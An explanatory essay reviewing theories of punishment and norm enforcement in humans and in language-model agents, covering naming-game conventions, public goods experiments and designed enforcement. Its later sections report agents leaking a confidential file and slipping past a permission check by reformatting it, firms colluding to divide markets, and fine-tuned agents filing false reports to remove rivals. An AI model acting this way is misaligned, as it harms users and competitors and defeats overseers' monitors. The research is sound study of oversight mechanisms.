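Suppose that half of all Signallers are trustworthy, and that a Chooser gains 1 point from a trustworthy partner but loses 2 to an exploitative one. A Chooser who picks at random then loses half a point on average. Suppose also that 40% of trustworthy Signallers but only 10% of exploitative ones would lose little by punishing, and that only these Signallers punish. Four out of five punishers are then trustworthy, so a Chooser who picks a punisher gains 0.4 points on average. Only 40% of non-punishers are trustworthy, so a Chooser who picks one loses 0.8. Choosers do best by accepting only punishers, which makes punishing worthwhile for Signallers who lose little by it.

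Jordan and colleagues tested the idea online. Signallers first had the chance to punish a selfish stranger. Choosers then decided how much money to entrust to the Signallers. The experimenters tripled that money, and the Signallers decided how much to return. Among 397 pairs, Choosers entrusted punishers with 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers. Their trust was justified, because punishers returned 8 percentage points more.

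Most of the advantage disappeared when Signallers could also show their character by sharing money with a stranger. The proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%, and punishers received only 4 points more than non-punishers and were no more generous in return. Helping remained a strong signal in both cases. In a later experiment, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, having an observer likewise increased helping more than punishing. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82% of choices favoured a partner who had compensated the victim. Some punishment probably does improve the punisher's reputation, but mostly when people have no better way to show that they can be trusted.

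Anonymous punishment is harder for this account to explain. The bystanders in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments had no audience, yet many of them paid to punish. Jordan and colleagues suggest that moral outrage carries over from daily life, where other people usually are watching. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) reviews a related idea about helping, that people may do best to err on the side of cooperating if mistaking a lasting relationship for a single encounter is worse than the reverse. But it also cites evidence that people cooperate less when nobody can see them, so the carry-over is at best partial. Cultural group selection also has difficulty here, because it predicts cooperation within the group, and participants in an anonymous game have no particular reason to think of the other players as part of their group.

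### Punishing only when others will join

A punisher can also avoid most of the loss from punishing by waiting until others will join in. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, who had helped build the 2003 model of competing groups, simulated groups of 18 people that stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, people who are willing to punish give up some of their payoff to signal it. They then punish free-riders only if enough others have also signalled.

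Punishers lose much less when they act together, because a heavily outnumbered free-rider can hardly fight back. If contributing to the common project uses up 1 point, someone who punishes a free-rider alone loses 1.5 points in the main version of the model. Six punishers acting together lose about 0.04 points each, or 0.25 in total.

Willing punishers do better than other people only in groups that have exactly as many of them as punishment requires. If one of them dropped out of such a group, both punishment and cooperation would stop. In a group with more punishers than it needs, a dropout would keep the benefits of cooperation without having to punish. When a contribution produces twice what the contributor gives up, and each punisher will act only if at least three others will too, the population can settle into a stable mixture of punishers and second-order free-riders in which both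 types do equally well. Nobody in this mixture is making a sacrifice, and the average member is better off than in a population without punishers.

Punishment is hard to establish when few people are willing to punish. If 1% of people are willing and groups form at random, a punisher in a group of 18 has roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of finding at least three others. Nearly all punishers then bear the burden of signaling and get nothing in return. With 20% of the population willing, the chance is about 69%. Punishers can still spread from small numbers in the model if they are somewhat more likely than chance to end up together, as they would be in groups that include relatives. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider the required degree of relatedness consistent with genetic data from hunter-gatherers.

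This makes the model less of a rival to group selection than it first appears. When people tend to be grouped with others like themselves, groups differ more than they would by chance, and *F* in the Price condition measures those differences. Individual advantage can keep coordinated punishment going, but in this model it can't start the punishment without some sorting of people into groups. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) discusses another way punishment could start, in a model where people can opt out of the joint project and fend for themselves. This option allows punishers to increase from small numbers without adding a rival group.

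### People as authors of their own norms

Smith doesn't dispute that groups compete, or that better-organised groups have displaced others throughout history. He objects to the psychology in many versions of the theory, in which people adopt the norms around them and punish violators simply because they are violators. He argues that people judge norms by what they get out of them and try to change the ones that serve them badly.

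Smith cites evidence that people in economic games tend to imitate whoever earns most, which often reduces cooperation because the top earners are the most selfish. He also cites evidence that people ignore norms they profess. Mukogodo parents in Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. In their community, which is poorer than its neighbours, daughters have better marriage prospects than sons. Smith also describes experiments in which people punished selectively, in ways that could win them better treatment later, rather than every time somebody broke a norm.

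His best example comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In the 1970s, the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was exhausting its fish stocks. After about ten years of trial and error, the fishers settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everybody and let them quickly detect and punish cheats. They didn't copy it from a more successful village, and no village had to fail for the system to emerge. A decade is far too short for conflict between groups to have produced the change.

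Communities can also write rules that make punishing profitable. According to Smith, many communities that manage a common resource let punishers keep the fines. However, Alam and Rai found that paid punishers made people share less. When the rules let punishers take money only from people who had kept everything, sharing increased, and it increased most where the punishers were paid. Paying enforcers may therefore work better when a rule limits whom they can fine.

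The same experiments count against the idea that people choose rules well. Alam and Rai let 399 participants who stood to receive a share decide what kind of punisher, if any, would watch over the person dividing the money. The most popular choice, at 42.5%, was a paid punisher, and participants also tended to pick severe punishment. Those choices cut their earnings by about 20% compared with having no punisher. But they chose only once, whereas the fishers of Alanya had ten years to correct their mistakes.

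The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has explored how a group could improve its norms through conflict among its members. In *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, Noblit and Hadfield (2023) model a newcomer, the "change agent", who joins a group that enforces one norm. The change agent follows a different norm and punishes everyone who doesn't. The group's other members give in if fighting the change agent would harm them more than fighting all the remaining followers of the old norm.

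In a group of ten, suppose that an agent loses 1 point per round for each ordinary member it is in dispute with, and that the two norms are equally easy to follow. A member who switches sides then has disputes with eight others, so the change agent must be able to impose a loss of more than 8 points on a member who refuses. The change agent itself loses 9 points in the first round because it is in dispute with all nine other members. If the group can expect to last nine more rounds, the change agent comes out ahead only if the new norm leaves each member more than 1 point per round better off than the old one. The change agent's own gain therefore depends on how much the new norm benefits the group, so useful norms can replace worse ones without competition between groups.

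Noblit and Hadfield call the conditions highly restrictive. One person must be a more formidable opponent than nearly the whole group, and that strength must come from following the new norm, not from allies. Once the new norm is in place, it is as hard to dislodge as any other, however little it benefits anyone. The model also assumes that everyone gains equally from a given norm. Where interests differ, as they may between men and women, they expect conflict to produce norms that favour one side. Axelrod reached a similar conclusion by simulating a group of 20 alongside a group of 10. Members of the larger group also lost less when punished. With metanorms, the stronger group could restrain the weaker one more easily than the other way round.

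### How often people punish, and whom

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that people rarely punish others at a loss to themselves outside laboratory experiments, which counts against the view that people regularly make sacrifices to uphold useful norms. In his reading of the anthropological record, there is no good evidence that small egalitarian societies rely on such punishment to maintain cooperation. They use measures that burden the punisher less, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance, and larger communities create institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden. This is what one would expect if people punish mainly when it requires little sacrifice, and it fits the Quebec survey, in which most participants said they would do nothing.

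Bowles, Boyd and colleagues replied to Guala in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*. Two of them, Mathew and Boyd, had documented the beatings and fines that Turkana communities impose on cowards. Both sides agree that real punishment is usually a joint effort, but they disagree about how much each person still loses by taking part. Nobody has measured that loss well enough to settle the matter.

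In 2008, the economists Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on a public goods game with punishment that they had run in cities around the world. In some places, participants punished generous contributors as well as free-riders, often enough to cancel the usual benefit of punishment to cooperation. Revenge is one likely motive, since people who had been punished for giving too little could punish those they suspected of doing it. A group whose members are more willing to punish therefore won't necessarily enforce a cooperative norm or do better than other groups.

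Boyd, Gintis and Bowles acknowledge the problem but blame it partly on the experiments. Participants usually have to punish individually, without consulting each other, whereas in the societies that anthropologists study, people talk first and seldom act unless most of the group considers the punishment legitimate. When experimenters let participants communicate or coordinate, punishment often raises the group's average earnings. A defender could add that the theory predicts harmful punishment until competition between groups has eliminated it. But that reply is hard to test, because it fits both good and bad norms.

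Defenders of group selection also deny that it is an alternative to self-interest. Smith quotes Boyd's later statement that the theory predicts beneficial norms maintained by self-interest, "not that people will be altruists". If both sides agree that self-interest maintains norms, Smith's case depends on whether people can find the good ones by themselves. Although Noblit and Hadfield are looking for an alternative to group selection, they repeat two of its defenders' strongest points, that people often can't explain why their customs are useful and that deliberate attempts to improve institutions often fail. Alanya shows that a village can solve a problem by designing its own institutions, but a handful of successful cases can't show how often villages do so.

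### What this view predicts for AI agents

Axelrod noted that his selection rule could stand for trial-and-error learning as well as reproduction, so the individual view makes fairly definite predictions about reinforcement-learning agents. Agents in a single population with no rival groups should learn to punish rule-breakers wherever punishing gains them more reward than it loses them. This is most likely in small groups whose members meet repeatedly. It could also happen where agents choose partners by their past behavior, or where several agents can share the losses from punishing.

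If a designer removes those benefits to the individual, for example by giving agents new, anonymous partners after every round, punishment should fade even if the whole population would be better off with it. Metanorms should fade too, unless something in the agents' design ties punishing offenders to punishing those who let them off. Adding competition between groups should make little difference, except where it changes what an individual agent gains by punishing. If punishing already benefited individual agents but they did it only when groups competed, that would be strong evidence against the individual view.

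Coordinated punishment may start more easily among AI agents than among people. It has trouble starting because the first few punishers seldom meet, but an operator can put punishers together from the start by filling a team with copies of one agent that punishes. The individual-advantage explanation applies to language-model agents only if they infer from the record that punishing benefits them, or if an operator keeps copying the agents with the highest payoffs.

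In either case, the agents would enforce whatever rules benefited the enforcers. People outside the group would gain only to the extent that the agents' rewards depended on how those people fared.

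## The case that language models bring their norms from training

Competition between groups and individual advantage both explain how a population without norms could acquire them, but language-model agents never start without norms. Developers first train the underlying model to predict a large amount of human text, including many accounts of people sharing, queueing, cheating and getting told off. They then fine-tune this base model to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. On the inheritance view, most of the norms that appear among language-model agents come from these two stages, so explaining them requires neither rival groups nor payoffs.

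Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, discuss a clear example, an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A model saw a question it could answer correctly on its own, along with the same wrong answer from several other participants. In many cases the model switched to their answer, even though the participants were only lines of text and couldn't reward it for agreeing or penalise it for dissenting. Two of the four model families conformed much less after fine-tuning, which suggests that the conformity came from the human text they were trained on. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity, meaning that the model reproduces conformity without the reactions to one another by which people sustain it.

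Fine-tuning may also add dispositions of its own. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's most advanced models mostly cooperated even in the final round of a repeated game, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. People typically cooperate in the final round only 10% to 20% of the time. The models' written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit, and the paper suggests that Anthropic's training instilled cooperation as a value in itself.

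### A naming game without punishment

The best-known evidence that language-model populations can produce something new comes from *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). The experiments used populations of 24 agents, all running the same model, and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent in the pair chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed its last five interactions and told it to maximise its own points. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, and agents got no reward for population-wide agreement.

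The populations still agreed on a single name. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 rounds of play across the population. It took longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from 26 names.

Groups settled on some names much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when tested alone. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a simpler game with two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction they chose it 56% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents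 used M, others became more likely to score by using it too, so the small difference grew.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival name. In human experiments, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the language-model populations, the necessary share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already in place. At the low end, one committed agent was enough to overturn the convention in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

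This result is only a convention on the narrower definition of a norm, which requires disapproval or punishment. The prompt described the 50-point loss as a punishment, but the experimenters imposed it on both players whenever the names they chose differed. An agent couldn't single out an offender, because it chose its name before seeing its partner's and didn't know who the partner was. Anagnou and Salge still classify the result as a norm, because their definition only requires that agents can affect something that matters to one another.

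### Games the models already know

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that even the convention was new. They showed 14 language models the rules of the naming game, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one option. The agents could therefore have been reproducing published findings about such games.

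*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers' response, reports that models always answered "one" when asked how many opponents they faced. The textbook advice for a player with one partner is to stick with the first name that works. But if every agent in a population followed that advice, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree. Textbook knowledge also wouldn't explain why a few committed agents could overturn an established name. The reply defends the findings on collective bias and tipping points well, because nobody could have predicted them from the models' answers. It defends the finding of agreement less well, because the training data includes the general idea that such games end in agreement.

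Disguising a game doesn't reliably stop a model from recognizing it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models played disguised versions of simple games such as tic-tac-toe about as well as the originals, and often named the original game in their reasoning. Smaller models may depend more on familiar cues. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model that had solved textbook games perfectly. Given unfamiliar games as bare payoff tables, with four attempts at each, the model found a near-optimal strategy for 34% of games with two options per player and 2% of games with five.

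The words used to describe a game can affect a model's behaviour as much as the game itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three fairly large models cooperated in all 50 rounds when asked only for a move. The models still did so when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but the pattern disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Much of the behaviour therefore depended on the labels, though an observer who saw only the first version might have concluded that the models had a norm of cooperation.

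Anagnou and Salge also object that experimenters usually tell agents what to care about. The naming game's prompt made scoring points the objective, so the agents agreed largely because of the scoring rule. The same applies to experiments in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Human laboratory games also specify payoffs, but researchers know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models care about outside experiments. An agent that buys supplies for a company might have instructions to get a good deal and a trained tendency to be helpful to the seller, with no score attached to either. Its behaviour would depend heavily on its training, which most of these experiments aren't designed to examine.

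### Contributions that help nobody

Behaviour that the payoffs can't explain is more informative. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, which leaves each with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of

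40 × (1 − *p*).

The group therefore gains from reaching the target only when the risk *p* is above one half. At a 10% risk, players who contribute nothing keep 36 units on average. Human groups in an earlier version of the game reached the target in half their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models in groups of identical copies. Four contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although this made them poorer and helped nobody. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. So Huynh and colleagues also tried neutral wording, and then added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution out of 40 units.

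| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff as goal | 10% risk, own payoff as goal | 90% risk, own payoff as goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

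Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk, but stating the goal nearly eliminated the contributions of Claude Haiku and Gemini. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing a small amount at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk. When asked separately, three of the models could usually say which strategy paid better at a given risk, yet they contributed about the same amount whichever strategy that was. This is a problem for the individual-advantage view, which requires that language-model agents act on what the record implies about their payoffs.

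Huynh and colleagues call the behaviour a default. A norm of helping the group wouldn't require contributions that help nobody, and the agents couldn't penalise anyone who gave less. The default may come from fine-tuning, or an equal split may be the obvious answer to a problem with a target and a fixed number of players. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it covers only one game.

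Agents that contribute similar amounts can also hold different beliefs about what others do and what one ought to do. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) measured both kinds of belief in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four, with the same multiplier of 1.6 as the game described earlier. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, and added the answers to that agent's later prompts.

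Merely asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10 across four small models. The agents' answers also grew more alike over 20 rounds, although they agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. In three of the models, an agent that gave less than it had called acceptable tended to give more in the next round. GPT-4o mini showed no clear effect of this kind.

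This is better evidence of a norm than matching contributions alone. But the experimenters supplied part of the norm themselves, because their prompts also assigned each agent a tendency to cooperate and told it that it could adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group". Agents gave low contributors worse ratings, which affected who played with whom, but they had to rate everyone and lost nothing by doing it. The ratings had a small effect on what low contributors gave next, and group discussion had a much larger one. The experiment provides some evidence that agents shared expectations, but none that they would give anything up to enforce them.

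### How interaction changes what agents inherit

A disposition can come from training and still change when agents interact. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the naming game, used pairs of socially loaded words and simulated large populations from the models' measured choice probabilities. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

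Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. Large groups running on one model might therefore not differ at all in a convention of this kind, which would make *F* zero in the Price condition for cultural group selection. Groups running on different models could differ sharply. Qwen populations settled on "her" and Llama populations on "his", although single agents of the two models had nearly identical preferences.

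Interaction can also erode cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of seven small open models in games lasting 200 rounds. When agents could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, average cooperation was about 8 percentage points lower in models that had completed the first stage of fine-tuning, 11 points lower in models from later stages, and 1 point lower in base models. In a public goods game that returned 0.4 points to the giver for each point contributed, base models with the longer record contributed 57% of the time and the most fully trained versions 31%. The base models' rate barely changed when the return doubled, so it may partly reflect insensitivity to the game.

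The effect of training on norm-following varies by developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that fine-tuning made DeepSeek and Mistral models more inclined to follow cultural norms, while Llama and Qwen models gave more weight to personal preferences. Developers' training can therefore conflict with the influence of human text, which complicates the idea that developers simply train models to cooperate.

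Selection can also change a population's behaviour without changing any model. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents tended to copy whichever model earned more. In a population of six, this copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others in its group. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30, at moderate and high risk, the same process favoured Gemini, which gave almost exactly its fair share.

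Inherited behaviour may be harder to change outside the laboratory. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with about 2.6 million accounts. Individual agents barely adapted their posts to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and the content seemed to depend mainly on their model or initial prompt. But the study measured the content of posts, and agents on Moltbook had much less reason to match one another than agents in the naming game.

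### An observation that would separate the two

Suppose many groups of agents share computing time, and each group can give priority to either short jobs or long ones. All the agents use the same model and have the same instructions, which favour neither rule. An experimenter first tests each agent alone to see which choice, if any, it would penalise. If the agents all penalise the same choice in these tests, and every group later enforces a rule against it, training is enough to explain the norm.

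If some groups come to punish agents that put long jobs first while others punish those that put short jobs first, training can't explain the difference, because all the agents had the same training. The experimenter could then clear the agents' memories, which should end any punishment that depended on a group's history but not a tendency to punish that came from training. Repeating the test with the base model would help to show whether that tendency came from human text or from fine-tuning.

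The groups would have to be fairly small, because large populations can all reach the same outcome even when individual agents have no preference. The agents would also need a way to penalise a particular offender at some loss to themselves, which they didn't have in the naming game.

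## The case that enforcement has to be designed

The agents in the naming game couldn't penalise an offender because the experimenters gave them no way to. People who think enforcement has to be designed regard this as the normal situation for AI agents. Whoever runs the environment decides whether agents can report or fine one another, what counts as a breach and what happens to the offender. On this view, useful enforcement won't arise reliably unless somebody makes those decisions well. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, trace the idea back to the "social laws" that the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. These were constraints that a designer imposes on a population of programs to rule out harmful outcomes.

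### A shared answer to what counts as a breach

The theory comes mainly from Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In a group without police, an offender can often withstand one punisher but not several, so each potential punisher needs to know whether the others will call the same act wrong. According to *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), third-party punishment turns a cooperation problem into a coordination problem. Once enough members will punish free-riders, everyone does better by contributing, and the group only has to agree on what to punish. But punishment can sustain almost any rule, so there are many possible agreements.

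An institution, such as a chief, a court or a published list, can settle the question by declaring which acts are breaches. It works rather like a traffic light, which drivers do best to obey as long as other drivers do too. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone acts on a common signal and nobody gains by ignoring it.

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) show how such a signal can give people a reason to punish on someone else's behalf. In their model, two buyers regularly pay the same seller in advance. Suppose the price is 10 points and an honest delivery costs the seller 6, leaving a profit of 4. The seller saves 6 points by cheating one buyer. If only the victim refuses to buy next time, the seller loses 4 and still comes out ahead. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 8, which is more than it saved by cheating.

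The second buyer joins the boycott to get future protection. Suppose the goods are worth 15 points to each buyer and the seller gets a chance to cheat in a fifth of sales. An unprotected buyer gains an average of 2 points per period (0.8 × 15 − 10), and a fully protected one gains 5. A buyer who joins the boycott therefore gives up 2 points once and gains 3 more in every later period. If the declared rule covers only half of the ways the seller might cheat this buyer, the extra gain per period falls to 1.5 points. The second buyer would not join to support a rule that mostly protects the first.

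The boycott fails unless both buyers take part, so neither can leave it to the other. The model therefore avoids second-order free-riding without metanorms. This works only while every punisher is needed, as in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment.

A shared understanding that nobody planned could also coordinate a boycott. The main advantage of a deliberate institution is that it can revise which behaviour counts as a violation when circumstances or membership change. This is likely to matter for AI agents because operators can replace a whole population overnight.

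### Teaching a newcomer whose rules to follow

An institution is only useful if agents recognise its authority. Sarkar and colleagues built the normative module, a component meant to help language-model agents do this, and tested it in 2024 in a simulated farming village called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which of five fruits everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts, which included criticising anyone who picked the wrong fruit. The experimenters told a newcomer running on GPT-4 only to "be a good citizen".

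Before acting, an agent with the module predicted whether the village and each chieftain would criticise each possible harvest. It then gave more weight to the chieftains whose views matched the village's reactions. In one experiment, the only chieftain recommended apples, but the villagers ignored this advice and criticised anyone who picked them. With five villagers present, the agent with the module almost entirely stopped picking apples, while an ordinary agent went on picking them. In another experiment, the village obeyed one of several chieftains, and the agent with the module picked the approved fruit at least 90% of the time.

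These results show that an agent can learn which authority a group obeys. They are not evidence that agents would create such an authority or punish on its behalf, because the experimenters scripted the villagers' obedience and criticism. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study incentives to punish. They also ran each condition only three times.

Newer models still have trouble working out unstated rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed an agent in simulated cafés, shops and other settings where a hidden, arbitrary rule applied, such as which door to leave by. A red cross appeared over anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps of watching and acting, Claude Opus 5 completed its tasks without a violation in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7%. The models learned mostly from their own penalties and made little use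 of other agents' behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed a move was forbidden even though it had seen others make it 173 times without a penalty.

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn norms from public sanctions, but a language-model agent that joins a new group for an afternoon may not have time to learn each rule by breaking it. This is a good argument for announcing rules openly.

### Whether a written rule is enough

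If agents follow rules they have read, a designer might not need punishment. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave a planning agent a confidential file and a choice between a specialist in its own organisation and a more rewarding one elsewhere. The agent improperly sent the file out in 46 of 384 runs when its prompt had no restriction, in 27 when it had a brief rule, and in none when it had a detailed rule.

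A software check did worse than the detailed rule. It let through 22 violations because it relied on a permission label that the agent could change by reformatting the file. A second check, which traced the file's original permissions, let through none.

Written rules had much less effect in a market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents run competing firms that each decided how much of two products to make. The firms often divided the market, each specialising in one product and facing little competition there. The division was severe in 50% of 90 runs without any rules and in 44.4% of runs with a written ban. It was severe in only 5.6% of runs when an automatic monitor issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and suspended the firm as a last resort.

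Fines deter a profit-seeking agent if

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *S* is the loss it causes and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. If dividing the market is worth 100 points and the monitor catches half of all cases, the sanction must come to at least 200.

The two studies are compatible. The planning agent worked alone and made at most six decisions, whereas the firms had many rounds to discover that dividing the market was profitable. But the market result may look better than it is, because the monitor checked for concentration and specialisation, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used to score collusion. Firms that limited competition less visibly would have avoided both the fines and a bad score.

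The monitor was also a program with no stake in the market. No agent had to give anything up to punish another, so second-order free-riding could not occur. Designers can remove the problem this way wherever they can detect breaches themselves.

### Agents that report their rivals

On a large platform, an operator can't closely inspect everything agents do, so it may have to rely on them to report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested what happens when some of the agents are untrustworthy.

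Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on a social network, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked best. In the second, agents ran rival chatbot services and met in pairs to answer the same request, with five simulated users choosing the better reply. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished a lake that held up to 3,000 fish and collapsed if the stock fell below 100. Every agent's prompt included written norms adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's terms and a United Nations fisheries code. The prompt also described reporting violations as every agent's responsibility.

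Each population was half good agents and half bad ones. In the main version, the researchers created the bad agents by fine-tuning a model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The good agents received the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code. In other versions, the researchers created the bad agents with a prompt that told them to win at all costs, hinted that they could use the enforcement system against competitors, or openly instructed them to do so.

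Under the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones, and on the social network and in the chatbot market they also filed many false reports. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the fine-tuned agents to abuse the reporting system, but some explained the strategy in their written reasoning. One reported an agent with a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

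In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because an advertiser benefits from the removal of any competitor, whereas a fisher benefits most from the removal of those who take too many fish. If so, the agents were responding to what they stood to gain, as the individual-advantage view would predict. Agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too.

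The finding also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the chatbot market, pilot runs had produced few reports, so the researchers added a reminder to think about the leaderboard and about whether the last opponent deserved reporting. Mentioning the two together may have suggested the abuse, which weakens the finding slightly, although the good agents got the same reminder.

### Reliability and escalating penalties

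The obvious fix is to check reports before acting on them. In Ye and Steinhardt's Checked mechanism, a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. This helped, but every report used computing time, and false reporters could try again. A stricter mechanism, Backfire, removes the reporter if the check rejects the report. This deters abuse but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false accusations.

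Ye and Steinhardt's first remedy was to estimate each agent's reliability from its record. If the checker has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, then

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the checker steps in only when that score reaches 2/3, so a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, the newcomer's reliability falls to 1/2, and its next accusation triggers a check only if there are further reports against the same agent.

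An agent can exploit this mechanism, RepVote, by mixing false reports with true ones. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its reliability stays above 2/3 in the long run. The second remedy, EscRepVote, makes each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which gives

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

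The table shows the reliability of an agent with 10 confirmed reports under both rules and under an intermediate rule in which each false report counts as three.

| False reports | Each counts as 1 | Each counts as 3 | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

An agent that never falls below 2/3 can make 100 false reports out of 300 under the first rule, 42 under the second and only 9 under the third.

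Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it removed rule-breakers without removing compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better. The next table compares the fine-tuned bad agents with those explicitly prompted to abuse the system.

| Mechanism | Social, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Social, told to abuse | Chatbot, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
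|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire worked best against blatant abusers, who soon got themselves removed, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot market with fine-tuned agents. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and in 8 of them it needed less checking than Checked. An operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would have good reason to choose EscRepVote.

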